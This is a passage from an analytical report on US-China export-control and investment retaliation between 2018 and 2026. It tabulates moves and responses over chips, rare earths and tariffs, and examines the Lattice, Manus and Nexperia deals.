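China has so far answered the Treasury's outbound proposal only with statements, so the investment rules offer little evidence about how the two governments retaliate. Export controls have a much longer record. Since 2018 the United States has repeatedly restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies, China has restricted minerals that American factories need, and each government has reversed some of its measures. The table pairs the main moves with the apparent responses to them.

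| Move | Response | Delay | Match in kind and size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bans sales to ZTE (April 2018) | Xi appeals to Trump | Weeks | No ban in return | US lifts the ban after three months |
| US puts Huawei on the Entity List (May 2019) | China announces its own list of "unreliable" companies | 16 days | Same form, no effect until 2023 | US widens the restrictions |
| US chip controls (October 2022) | Trade complaint, then a review of Micron | 2 months, then nearly 6 | Same industry, much smaller | Controls stay and widen |
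| Dutch licences for chip equipment (June 2023) | Licences for gallium and germanium | 3 days | Similar | Both stay |
| Wider US chip controls (December 2024) | Ban on sending three minerals to the US | 1 day | Similar kind, smaller effect | China suspends its ban after 11 months; US controls stay |
| US tariffs (April 2025) | Equal tariff, plus rare-earth licences | 2 days | Tariff equal, licences extra | Tariffs fall in May; licences stay |
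| US warning about Huawei chips (May 2025) | Rare-earth exports stop; US then restricts design software and ethane | Days, then about two weeks | Much larger than the warning | Both back down by early July |
| US affiliates rule (September 2025) | Rare-earth rules with worldwide reach | 10 days | Same form, wider reach | Both suspend their rules |
| Import curbs by the US telecoms regulator and others (from December 2025) | Measures on drones, printers and certification | Up to 7 months | Close in kind | Unresolved |
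| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | Threat of countermeasures | 1 day | Words only by December 3 | Open |

### ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years. ZTE had pleaded guilty a year earlier to shipping American technology to Iran illegally, and the department found that the company had then lied about punishing the employees responsible. ZTE could not buy American chips and stopped its main operations within a month. Trump said that Xi had asked him to look into the matter. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

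China did not cut off an American company in return, and it had no export control system suited to doing so. Its officials now had reason to fear dependence on American chips, because the United States could close one of their largest technology companies in a few weeks. They also had reason to build up bargaining leverage, since they now knew that an American president would trade away a security penalty.

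The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, citing violations of sanctions on Iran, a few days after trade talks broke down. Trump suggested that Huawei might be part of a trade deal, but the restrictions remained in place after the two governments signed one in January 2020. Later that year the department extended them to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology.

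Sixteen days after the listing, China announced that it would draw up its own list of unreliable foreign companies. The list resembled the American one but had almost no effect, because the commerce ministry did not publish the rules until September 2020 and named no company until 2023. China's spending on its chip industry is a more plausible sign of fear. China set up a second, larger national chip fund in October 2019, but the first dated from 2014, and the government might well have renewed it without the listing.

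MOFCOM published a draft of China's Export Control Law in June 2017, ten months before the ZTE ban. American restrictions on ZTE and Huawei may have hurried the law along, but they did not give officials the idea. The law, passed in October 2020, lets the government take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes it as modelled heavily on the American system, with lists of controlled goods and restricted organisations.

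### The controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules applied to the whole country rather than to a few named buyers, and they covered some goods made abroad with American technology. CSIS notes that BIS claimed authority over chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

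No Chinese restriction provoked these rules. American officials cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, and CSIS adds that the Biden administration saw export controls as a powerful but underused tool. A frightened government might reason like this, but so might one that wanted to press an advantage. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, a journal article, argues that the United States had moved from defence to offence. It uses Stackelberg models, in which one player moves first and allows for how the other will respond, to show how the American lead in chips could force painful choices on China. Such a model assumes that American officials could foresee China's response. CSIS says that the controls brought responses officials had not anticipated, and if so, that assumption is too strong.

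China complained to the World Trade Organization about the American chip controls in December 2022. In March 2023 its internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In May the regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products, citing serious security problems that it did not describe. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, could supply similar chips, so the ban did China little harm. The ban hurt one American company and was narrower than the American controls, which held back a whole Chinese industry.

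How long China took to respond depends on what it was responding to. It opened its review of Micron nearly six months after the October controls, but three and a half months after the United States put YMTC, a Chinese competitor of Micron, on the Entity List in December. Japan announced its own limits on chip equipment on March 31, the day the review opened, so the review may also have been mainly a response to Japan.

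The timing is clearer for minerals. The Dutch government published its licensing rules for chip equipment on June 30, 2023, and on July 3 China announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. That October it announced licence requirements for graphite three days after BIS tightened its chip controls. When BIS widened them again on December 2, 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. Chinese officials must have had these measures ready and waited for an occasion to use them. The responses also became harsher, from a licence requirement that applied to every buyer to a ban on one country.

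The widest American extension of chip controls mostly affected other countries. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also used the rule to control the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) of some advanced systems whose developers keep them private. The Trump administration reversed this policy without requiring a concession from China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the administration announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule.

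### Counting companies on the Entity List

According to CSIS, the United States added about 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018 and about 50 a year from 2019 to 2022. It added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, more in those two years than in the previous nine combined.

The steepest rise in US export-control listings of Chinese companies came while China's countermeasures were still few and fairly mild, so it is hard to explain as a response to them. CSIS notes that many of the companies had helped Russia evade export controls, so part of the rise was a consequence of the war in Ukraine. That may not have reassured Chinese officials, since a company loses its American suppliers whatever the reason for its listing. CSIS thinks China saw the numbers as a sign that Washington distrusted large parts of its industry.

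The count of listed companies is also a poor measure of how severe the controls are. One entry may be a huge manufacturer and another a small trading firm. The October 2022 controls, which applied even to companies that were not on the list, hurt Chinese chipmakers more than most listings did. The Pentagon and the Treasury keep separate lists, each with more than 100 Chinese companies.

### Tariffs, rare earths and design software

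On April 2, 2025, Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, including an extra 34% on Chinese goods. Two days later China announced a 34% tariff of its own and required licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and missiles. It also put 11 American companies on its unreliable entity list, which barred them from trading with China and from making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). China thus restricted American investment in response to tariffs rather than to an American investment rule.

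After several further increases, the two governments agreed in Geneva on May 12 to cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days. The next day, BIS said it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a trade law bulletin. But BIS also warned companies that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, risked breaking American export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment.

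BIS could regard the warning as guidance about existing rules, while Chinese officials could regard it as a new attack on Huawei, one day after a truce. According to CSIS, China then stopped all rare-earth exports to every country. This is close to the misread move in the repeated game, where one side retaliates against something the other did not consider a breach. Which side an analyst blames for breaking the truce will depend on whether they treat the warning as routine or as a new restriction.

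The United States retaliated broadly. BIS sent companies letters restricting sales to China of chip-design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. CSIS sees no clear security reason for controlling ethane. In June the two governments agreed that China would issue licences for rare earths and that the United States would lift its new controls and allow licensed sales of the H20, an AI chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. CSIS believes the United States also promised, at least implicitly, not to issue new export controls on China.

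### The affiliates rule and the Busan truce

That understanding lasted about three months. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Until then, a subsidiary could often keep buying controlled goods even when its parent could not. The affiliates rule ended this for thousands of companies without adding any names to the Entity List.

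Ten days later China announced rare-earth controls that copied three American rules. China claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, as the United States does with foreign chips made with American technology. The controls also covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and they included a 50% ownership rule like the one BIS had just issued. Officials were to review exports intended for use in advanced chips, or in AI with potential military uses, case by case.

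China copied the American rules more closely in this round than in any earlier one, but its response went further than the affiliates rule. A German car-parts maker with no connection to the Entity List might have needed China's permission to sell a motor to a customer in France. The foreign-technology and minimum-share provisions resemble years-old American rules, which suggests that Chinese officials had been working on them for some time. They may have added the ownership provision after September 29.

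Trump threatened another 100% tariff. He met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year. China suspended the three new provisions and its December 2024 mineral ban. The rare-earth licences of April 2025 and the American chip controls stayed in place. CSIS wrote some months later that the United States had effectively paused every export control action that might affect China.

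### What each government did during the truce

*U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack*, a January 2026 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the administration did not answer Chinese cyberespionage with export controls or sanctions because it feared upsetting the truce. The Commerce Department also withdrew plans to restrict Chinese drones.

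The Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed a chip control in 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain chips to China. This is the closest the record comes to a test of how the other side responds when a restriction is eased. But the change came during a truce that both sides wanted, so it is hard to treat as unprompted.

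Other parts of the American government still imposed restrictions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms and is somewhat independent of the White House, restricted imports of foreign drones in December 2025. CNAS thought the FCC might have applied its rule to every country to avoid provoking China. By August 2026 the FCC had also acted on Chinese telecoms operators, testing laboratories, consumer routers and submarine cables, and the United States had limited imports of advanced robotics equipment and power inverters, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

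On August 5 China responded to these measures together. It began reviewing every export of drones and drone parts to the United States case by case, and it stopped American certification bodies from doing follow-up factory inspections for the Chinese safety mark. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) adds that MOFCOM opened its first national security investigation into foreign trade, on imported printers and copiers with foreign software. It also punished Compliance Testing, a US company that it accused of helping the FCC, and six organisations that it accused of supporting American sanctions over Xinjiang. Most of these steps mirror the American measures, with the drone export reviews matching those on drones and the inspection ban matching those on laboratories.

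MOFCOM called its response "overall restrained" and warned of further measures if the United States kept adding restrictions. The ministry cited both the FCC's measures since Busan and the recent curbs on robots and inverters, so the delay before its response could be counted as more than seven months or as a few weeks.

China's responses to new chip controls in 2026 have been milder. In May the United States moved to close a gap that had let the overseas units of Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that a MOFCOM spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls and urged it to stop. China announced no countermeasure with the statement.

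The truce was due to expire on November 10, 2026. The day before, AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that China would continue most of its suspensions until January 10, 2027. The measures still suspended included a 24% tariff, export controls on certain minerals, and measures against 11 companies on China's unreliable entity list and 16 on its export control list. China kept a 10% tariff and said it would watch whether the United States replaced tariffs that courts had struck down. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that both governments formalised the extension. The extension is shorter than the year agreed at Busan and gives either side an early chance to reconsider.

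### The remote-access rule

A week later, on November 16, BIS issued a rule on renting computing power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* that Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, but until then could legally rent them by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes contestable claims about whether some of those earlier rentals were lawful.

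Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of a chip's computing speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what a leading AI developer uses. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. Sellers also need licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers. Data centres that already exceed the threshold in serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

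The immediate pressure for the remote access rule came from a scandal in the United States over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rule was an old plan that the scandal helped to bring out, and there was no recent Chinese restriction to explain the timing. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) also mentions a 2025 bill by Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, to extend export controls to remote access, which the House of Representatives had passed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before the announcement that officials were finishing the rule and that it might help them answer criticism.

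China replied the next day. A commerce ministry spokesperson asked for consultation and promised countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Trump and Xi met two days later but did not resolve the dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

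As far as news reports show, China had carried out no countermeasure by December 3. On that day a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about Nvidia, said only that China's position on American chip controls was consistent, according to Phoenix's *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026). By then two and a half weeks had passed, longer than China took to retaliate with mineral restrictions in 2023 and 2024 but shorter than it took to act against Micron. MOFCOM may be waiting to see how BIS applies the rule or holding back its response until the truce runs out, or the threat may have been empty.

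### Fear, leverage and plans already made

The restrictions on Huawei and the controls of October 2022 look the most like measures driven by fear. US administrations of both parties kept them, and BIS kept closing gaps as Chinese buyers found ways around them. Apart from Trump's remarks about Huawei, officials mostly declined to say what they would accept in return for lifting them. But a government that simply wanted to keep China behind would have acted in much the same way.

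The ethane restriction looks like leverage, since it protected no secret and ended once China agreed to license rare earths. China's rare-earth licences of April 2025 also look like leverage, because China imposed them in response to a tariff. The Export Control Law and the remote-access rule had a long history before the events that seem to have prompted them. All three explanations apply to China's October 2025 system. Officials had probably prepared it earlier, whether from fear or for bargaining, and the affiliates rule gave them a reason to use it.

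The events of May and June 2025 come closest to a technology spiral. China's rare-earth stoppage would probably not have happened without the warning about Huawei, and the American software restrictions would not have happened without the stoppage. CSIS reports that Beijing then moved funding to Chinese makers of chip-design software, and that its urgency did not fade when the United States lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. Chinese chip designers had learned that they could lose their software at a week's notice. Beijing's response would meet all the conditions for a spiral, including a faster rival programme, although CSIS gives no figures for the funding. It also means that a restriction can speed up a rival's programme even when officials intend it only as leverage in negotiations and soon lift it.

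Both exchanges of 2025 nevertheless stopped within about three months. Each country controlled something the other could not quickly replace, so each could deter the other by threatening to withhold it. China also gained by standing firm. By November the United States had lifted the software restrictions, allowed sales of the H20 and suspended the affiliates rule. People usually invoke the deterrence model to argue that the United States must stand firm, but here it fits China's experience better. American officials could likewise conclude that their own restrictions win concessions, and if both governments believe this, they will keep creating new restrictions to bargain with.

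The restrictions that the two governments traded away were mostly new. The ZTE ban lasted three months, the software restrictions less than two, and the affiliates rule about six weeks. China's December 2024 mineral ban lasted eleven months, and China suspended its October 2025 provisions about four weeks after announcing them. The Huawei listing, the October 2022 controls, China's 2023 mineral licences and most Entity List entries stayed in place. The main exceptions are American. The United States eased chip licences in January 2026, which relaxed a policy several years old, and it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule under pressure from companies and allies. Older restrictions have defenders in government, and the businesses they hurt have already adapted or gone elsewhere. If the pattern holds, negotiators have the best chance of removing a restriction in its first year.

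Since Busan, China has acted against the FCC's import curbs but has only protested against two chip measures. In the repeated game with the payoffs used earlier, a player that lets more than a third of breaches go unpunished gives the other an incentive to cheat. But the November response may still come, and Chinese officials may object less to some chip controls than to others. Some could welcome a rule that pushes Chinese AI companies towards Chinese chips. The August measures do not seem to have brought the restraint that MOFCOM asked for, since China was protesting against American tariffs on drones two weeks later, as Global Times reported.

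Ten rounds between the same two governments are too few for any statistical test, and they are not independent, because officials remember the previous round. Trump's return to office in January 2025 also changed who made the decisions on the American side, so the larger and faster exchanges of 2025 could reflect his methods rather than an accelerating spiral.

The table also leaves out most of the occasions when a government held back. When the United States did not retaliate for Chinese cyberespionage, for example, there was no new rule to record. Such restraint is the best evidence for a stable bargain, so a list of rounds will always make relations look more like a spiral than they were.

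Motives are harder still to establish. On November 16 Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Public signs of an American official holding back for the sake of the truce are rare, but Trump was explaining a delay that his own Treasury secretary had criticised. China Daily reported that MOFCOM said it too had shown restraint, in August, to keep trade relations stable, though MOFCOM said this while announcing countermeasures.

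### An arms race, or a truce that left gaps

The CSIS researchers call this sequence an arms race in export controls. For decades, they argue, the United States used such controls narrowly, usually in agreement with allies, and did not trade them for other concessions. After 2022 it used them widely and on its own, and in 2025 it bargained with them. China built a similar system, and its controls will become more powerful as its technology improves. The researchers say American behaviour effectively gives China licence to do the same.

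They also think that bargaining has damaged the controls themselves. Allies have less reason to give up sales to China if Washington may soon trade the restriction away. Exporters suffer too. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56% said that BIS took more than 180 days on average to review a licence, and 54% said that they had lost business because of delays. The survey shows that slow licensing hurts exporters, but not whether China would have built its own controls anyway. The 2017 draft of its law suggests that it would have built some.

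Those who want tighter controls think the US government held back too much in the same years. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, welcomed the remote-access rule and said China had exploited such loopholes for years. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, a short commentary in the conservative magazine National Review, called further limits on remote use good and overdue news but asked whether Beijing would retaliate. On this view, Chinese developers trained their models on rented American chips while Washington avoided new controls to protect the truce.

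The gap existed before the truce, however. Remote access was possible throughout the Biden administration, while BIS was adding hundreds of Chinese companies to the Entity List. The truce may have delayed a remedy by some months. We also can't infer much about China's aims from the renting, since a company that wants better software and an army that wants better weapons would both rent the fastest chips they could get.

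The disagreement is partly about how quickly China can replace what it loses. If it can find substitutes within a few years, each new control causes only a short delay and strengthens a competitor. If good substitutes are a decade away, gaps in the controls matter more and retaliation may be worth enduring. Both camps can accept that China wanted its own chips before 2018 and wants them more now.

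CSIS proposes that the two governments negotiate general limits on export controls, such as standards for adding and removing companies, checks on end users, and limits on how far each country's rules apply abroad. The remote-access rule would be an awkward starting point, because it depends on regulating data centres in other countries, and China designed its suspended rare-earth provisions to reach just as far. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold need licences by February 17, 2027. The truce expires on January 10, so China may have to decide whether to extend it before it knows how many licences BIS will grant.

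## Deals that were blocked, undone or seized

Export controls show what the two governments did to each other. Individual deals also show how founders, investors and third countries reacted, and how a company that tries to satisfy one government can provoke the other.

### Lattice: a refusal before closing

In September 2017 President Trump stopped Canyon Bridge, an investment firm backed by Chinese state money, from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon maker of programmable chips, for $1.3 billion. The White House's reasons included the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role in the purchase and the US government's use of Lattice chips.

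The deal had not closed, so Lattice stayed independent after the CFIUS review. China took no visible countermeasure. Within two weeks Canyon Bridge, which had Chinese funding, agreed instead to buy Imagination Technologies, a British chip designer, on terms that excluded Imagination's American business. Britain's screening powers were much weaker at the time.

### Manus: from Beijing to Singapore to Meta

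Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed its early version, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers, a guide to law firms. When Manus appeared in March 2025, Chinese state media called it the next DeepSeek.

In April 2025 Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and one of its partners joined the board. The US Treasury soon asked Benchmark whether the new outbound investment rules covered the deal. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that several American law firms had told Benchmark the rules did not apply. The lawyers said Manus was a "wrapper" that ran on models from companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba and trained none of its own. They also thought the company was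 not technically Chinese, because its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in four countries. But Manus adjusted some of the models it used, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had written publicly of the agent's "emergent capabilities".

Over the next few months the company left China. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), it closed its offices in Wuhan and Beijing, deleted its Chinese social media account and dismissed its Chinese employees except a core team, which moved to Singapore.

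American rules probably encouraged the move to Singapore. UTS (2026), an Australian university, writes that investors feared American outbound scrutiny and that the founders also wanted a multi-billion-dollar sale. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) adds that a Singaporean company might have found it easier to get Nvidia's best chips. But KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* cites reports that the main motive was to escape tighter regulation in China. The company's Singapore entity also dates from August 2023 (TechNode, 2025), well before Benchmark invested and more than a year before the outbound rules took effect, so the founders already had somewhere to move when the Treasury's questions gave them another reason to leave.

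On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the companies never disclosed it. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. Those promises suited American law, because Part 850 exempts purchases that buy out every Chinese owner and leave a company that is no longer Chinese under its tests. Officials in Beijing took the promises to mean that China would keep nothing of the company.

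### The order to undo the deal

China's Ministry of Commerce said on January 8, 2026 that it would check the purchase against the rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and cross-border mergers. In March, the NDRC summoned Ji and his co-founder Xiao Hong, who both lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. On April 27, the NDRC's security review office published a one-sentence order that prohibited the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project" and told the parties to undo it.

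The ministry's January list did not include the security review. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's note, explains why officials may have preferred it. The rules on technology exports and data do not let them reverse a change of ownership, and an antitrust case would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published decision. The export rules also fit the case poorly. According to Chambers, the nearest entry in China's catalogue of restricted technologies covered speech and interaction software only if it was designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. The controls on AI technologies that China proposed in October would be much harder for a company like Manus to avoid.

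Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. China's inbound rules cover indirect investment, and Chambers infers from the word "project" that the office was tracking a product and its team across the border, regardless of which company held them. CFIUS had taken a similar approach to ByteDance when it reopened the 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, an app run from Shanghai, because the app had American users.

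By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees, all in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, so China's claim rested largely on where the company's technology had come from. No published rule specifies when a Chinese origin stops counting, so a founder who left China five years ago cannot tell whether the Manus order applies to them.

The order was hard to carry out and could not undo what engineers at the two companies had learned from each other. Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and investors including Tencent and HongShan had already received their money, Gordon reported. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta cut off Manus's access to its data systems in June, while the founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. On August 11 Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users might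 lose data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

Meta could have tried to ignore a Chinese order about a Singaporean company, but it earns a lot from Chinese advertisers, and the two founders were reportedly stuck in China. These practical pressures probably mattered more than the legal argument about indirect investment.

### Retaliation, protection or law enforcement

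Some observers saw the order as a reply to the United States. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said it "mirrors U.S. export controls, entity lists, and investment curbs", according to AP's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Gordon notes that China built many of its legal tools in response to American sanctions and investment bans.

The timing doesn't support retaliation very well. Chinese officials took up the case within days of Meta's announcement and didn't tie it to any new American restriction. The order came during a truce and less than a month before Trump was due in Beijing, which was a bad time to provoke the United States but a good time to gain something to trade. Geopolitechs wondered whether the case would come before an investment board that the two governments had agreed to set up. If China wanted the case as a bargaining chip, it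 never traded it away, because the companies still had to separate.

Others think that Beijing was protecting technology. Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, argues that an AI company's valuable asset is its research capacity, including its people, so a sale moves the asset abroad even if no file crosses a border. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, a Beijing lawyer's analysis, says the deal might also have strengthened the United States at China's expense. This reading fits officials' other actions. In March they warned AI founders against transferring talent abroad, and Bloomberg reported warnings to ByteDance and to Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, over American investment.

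But it is not clear that Manus had much technology to protect. Chinese commentators argued for months, without settling the question, about whether it was a breakthrough or a clever assembly of other companies' models. Benchmark's lawyers had told the firm that it was an assembly. If the lawyers were right, there was little reason to worry about either the investment or the sale, yet Washington intervened in the first and Beijing in the second. Beijing may have cared less about Manus's code than about the example the sale would set for founders with more valuable technology.

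The order could also be ordinary law enforcement. Zhou thinks officials saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade review, and Gordon compares the case with Didi, the ride-hailing company that regulators investigated days after it listed in New York. But the NDRC did not accuse anyone of breaking a rule. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law". That may be true, but it would not have prevented the order. A security review assesses whether a deal is dangerous, and both countries can block a legal one, as the United States did with Lattice.

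Protection is the most convincing of these explanations, especially if it includes preventing similar departures. Law enforcement explains the tone of the investigation, and rivalry with the United States explains why an American buyer made things worse. China had resisted losing well-known companies long before the contest over AI. Zhou sees the same instincts in two failed bids from the 2000s, Coca-Cola's for the juice maker Huiyuan and the American firm Carlyle's for the construction machinery maker Xugong.

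Even without retaliation, each government's rules made the other's problem worse. American rules gave Manus a reason to leave China, its departure gave Chinese officials a reason to assert power over companies that had left, and the Treasury then proposed its broader tests of Chinese control. That resembles a spiral, except that the governments affected each other through the company rather than directly. The resemblance is weaker if the founders would have left anyway, and Chinese companies were moving to Singapore before the American outbound rules existed, including the fashion retailer Shein, which moved its headquarters there in 2022.

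### Nexperia: an intervention years after the sale

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes billions of transistors and other basic chips, mostly for cars and electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). Although Nexperia has nothing to do with advanced AI, the case is relevant because a government moved against a foreign owner years after allowing the purchase, and because American rules affected everyone's choices.

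The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025 American officials told Dutch officials that it was "problematic" that Wingtech's owner, Zhang Xuezheng, was still Nexperia's chief executive, and that he would almost certainly have to go, according to minutes that a Dutch court quoted. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) reports that Nexperia's European managers were already in conflict with Zhang. They wanted to make the company less dependent on China, and he refused. He dismissed several of them and ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed.

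On September 29 the United States issued the affiliates rule, which extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia. On September 30 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency supply law that let him block or reverse company decisions. No minister had used it before. In October a court in Amsterdam, in a case that Nexperia's own officials had brought, suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

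Karremans told parliament that no other country had pressed him. That can be literally true, since the American warning concerned access to the US market and nobody has produced a request to take over the company. The Dutch government said in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that it acted because Zhang had been moving assets, money and technology out of Nexperia. The judges also found reasons to doubt how he ran the company, and the court says the minister's order played no part in its decision.

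American policy still affected both sides of the dispute. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* mentions signs that the director, Zhang, changed strategy without consulting colleagues "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". The Dutch government was trying to get Nexperia exempted from the affiliates rule. If the court's suspicion is correct, Zhang moved early because he expected a restriction, and the minister intervened because Zhang had moved. That would be an example, within one company, of the pressure to act before a shift in power that the formal models describe.

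China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* dates the ban to October 4, while the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) dates it to October 14, both after the Dutch order. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Carmakers warned that they were running out of cheap but essential chips, and Honda shut a factory in Mexico, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025).

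Under the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, the United States suspended the affiliates rule and China agreed to allow exports of Nexperia's chips again. On November 19 Karremans suspended his order and called China's steps a show of goodwill.

### A company that stayed split

The governments had backed down in seven weeks, but the court's measures stayed in place and the company split in two. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025. Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026. The Chinese arm sought new wafer sources and restarted the Dongguan plant, while the Dutch side added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

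Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and to regain control of Nexperia, and the court there froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says that the ruling has no legal effect in China and that it will appeal.

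The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia may now look for new investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech accused them of "expropriation", which they deny. They also say that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several major countries. So American policy still affects the company a year after the United States suspended the rule that started the crisis. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive told Reuters in November that Nexperia and its China operations could still reunite. Each month that the two halves invest separately makes that harder.

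### The country in the middle

The Netherlands wanted Nexperia exempted from the American affiliates rule, and it wanted chips from a Chinese factory. Trump and Xi settled both issues in South Korea without the Dutch government. The Dutch intervention concerned one company's management, but Chinese officials had reason to see it as part of an American campaign because it came the day after the affiliates rule. Singapore had no comparable dispute with either government over Manus, yet a company registered there faced an American inquiry and then a Chinese order.

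Kam argues that Singapore's neutrality attracts Chinese AI companies but does not protect the country from the consequences. She proposes that Southeast Asian governments check who controls an AI investor, where its technology was made and how it gets its chips. Such checks might reassure Washington and Beijing, but they would also make it harder for founders to use Singapore to avoid scrutiny from both governments, a large part of why it appeals to them.

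### How the cases compare

| | Lattice | Manus | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A bid with Chinese state money behind it | Sale to an American company after the move abroad | Suspected transfers by the Chinese owner as an American restriction approached |
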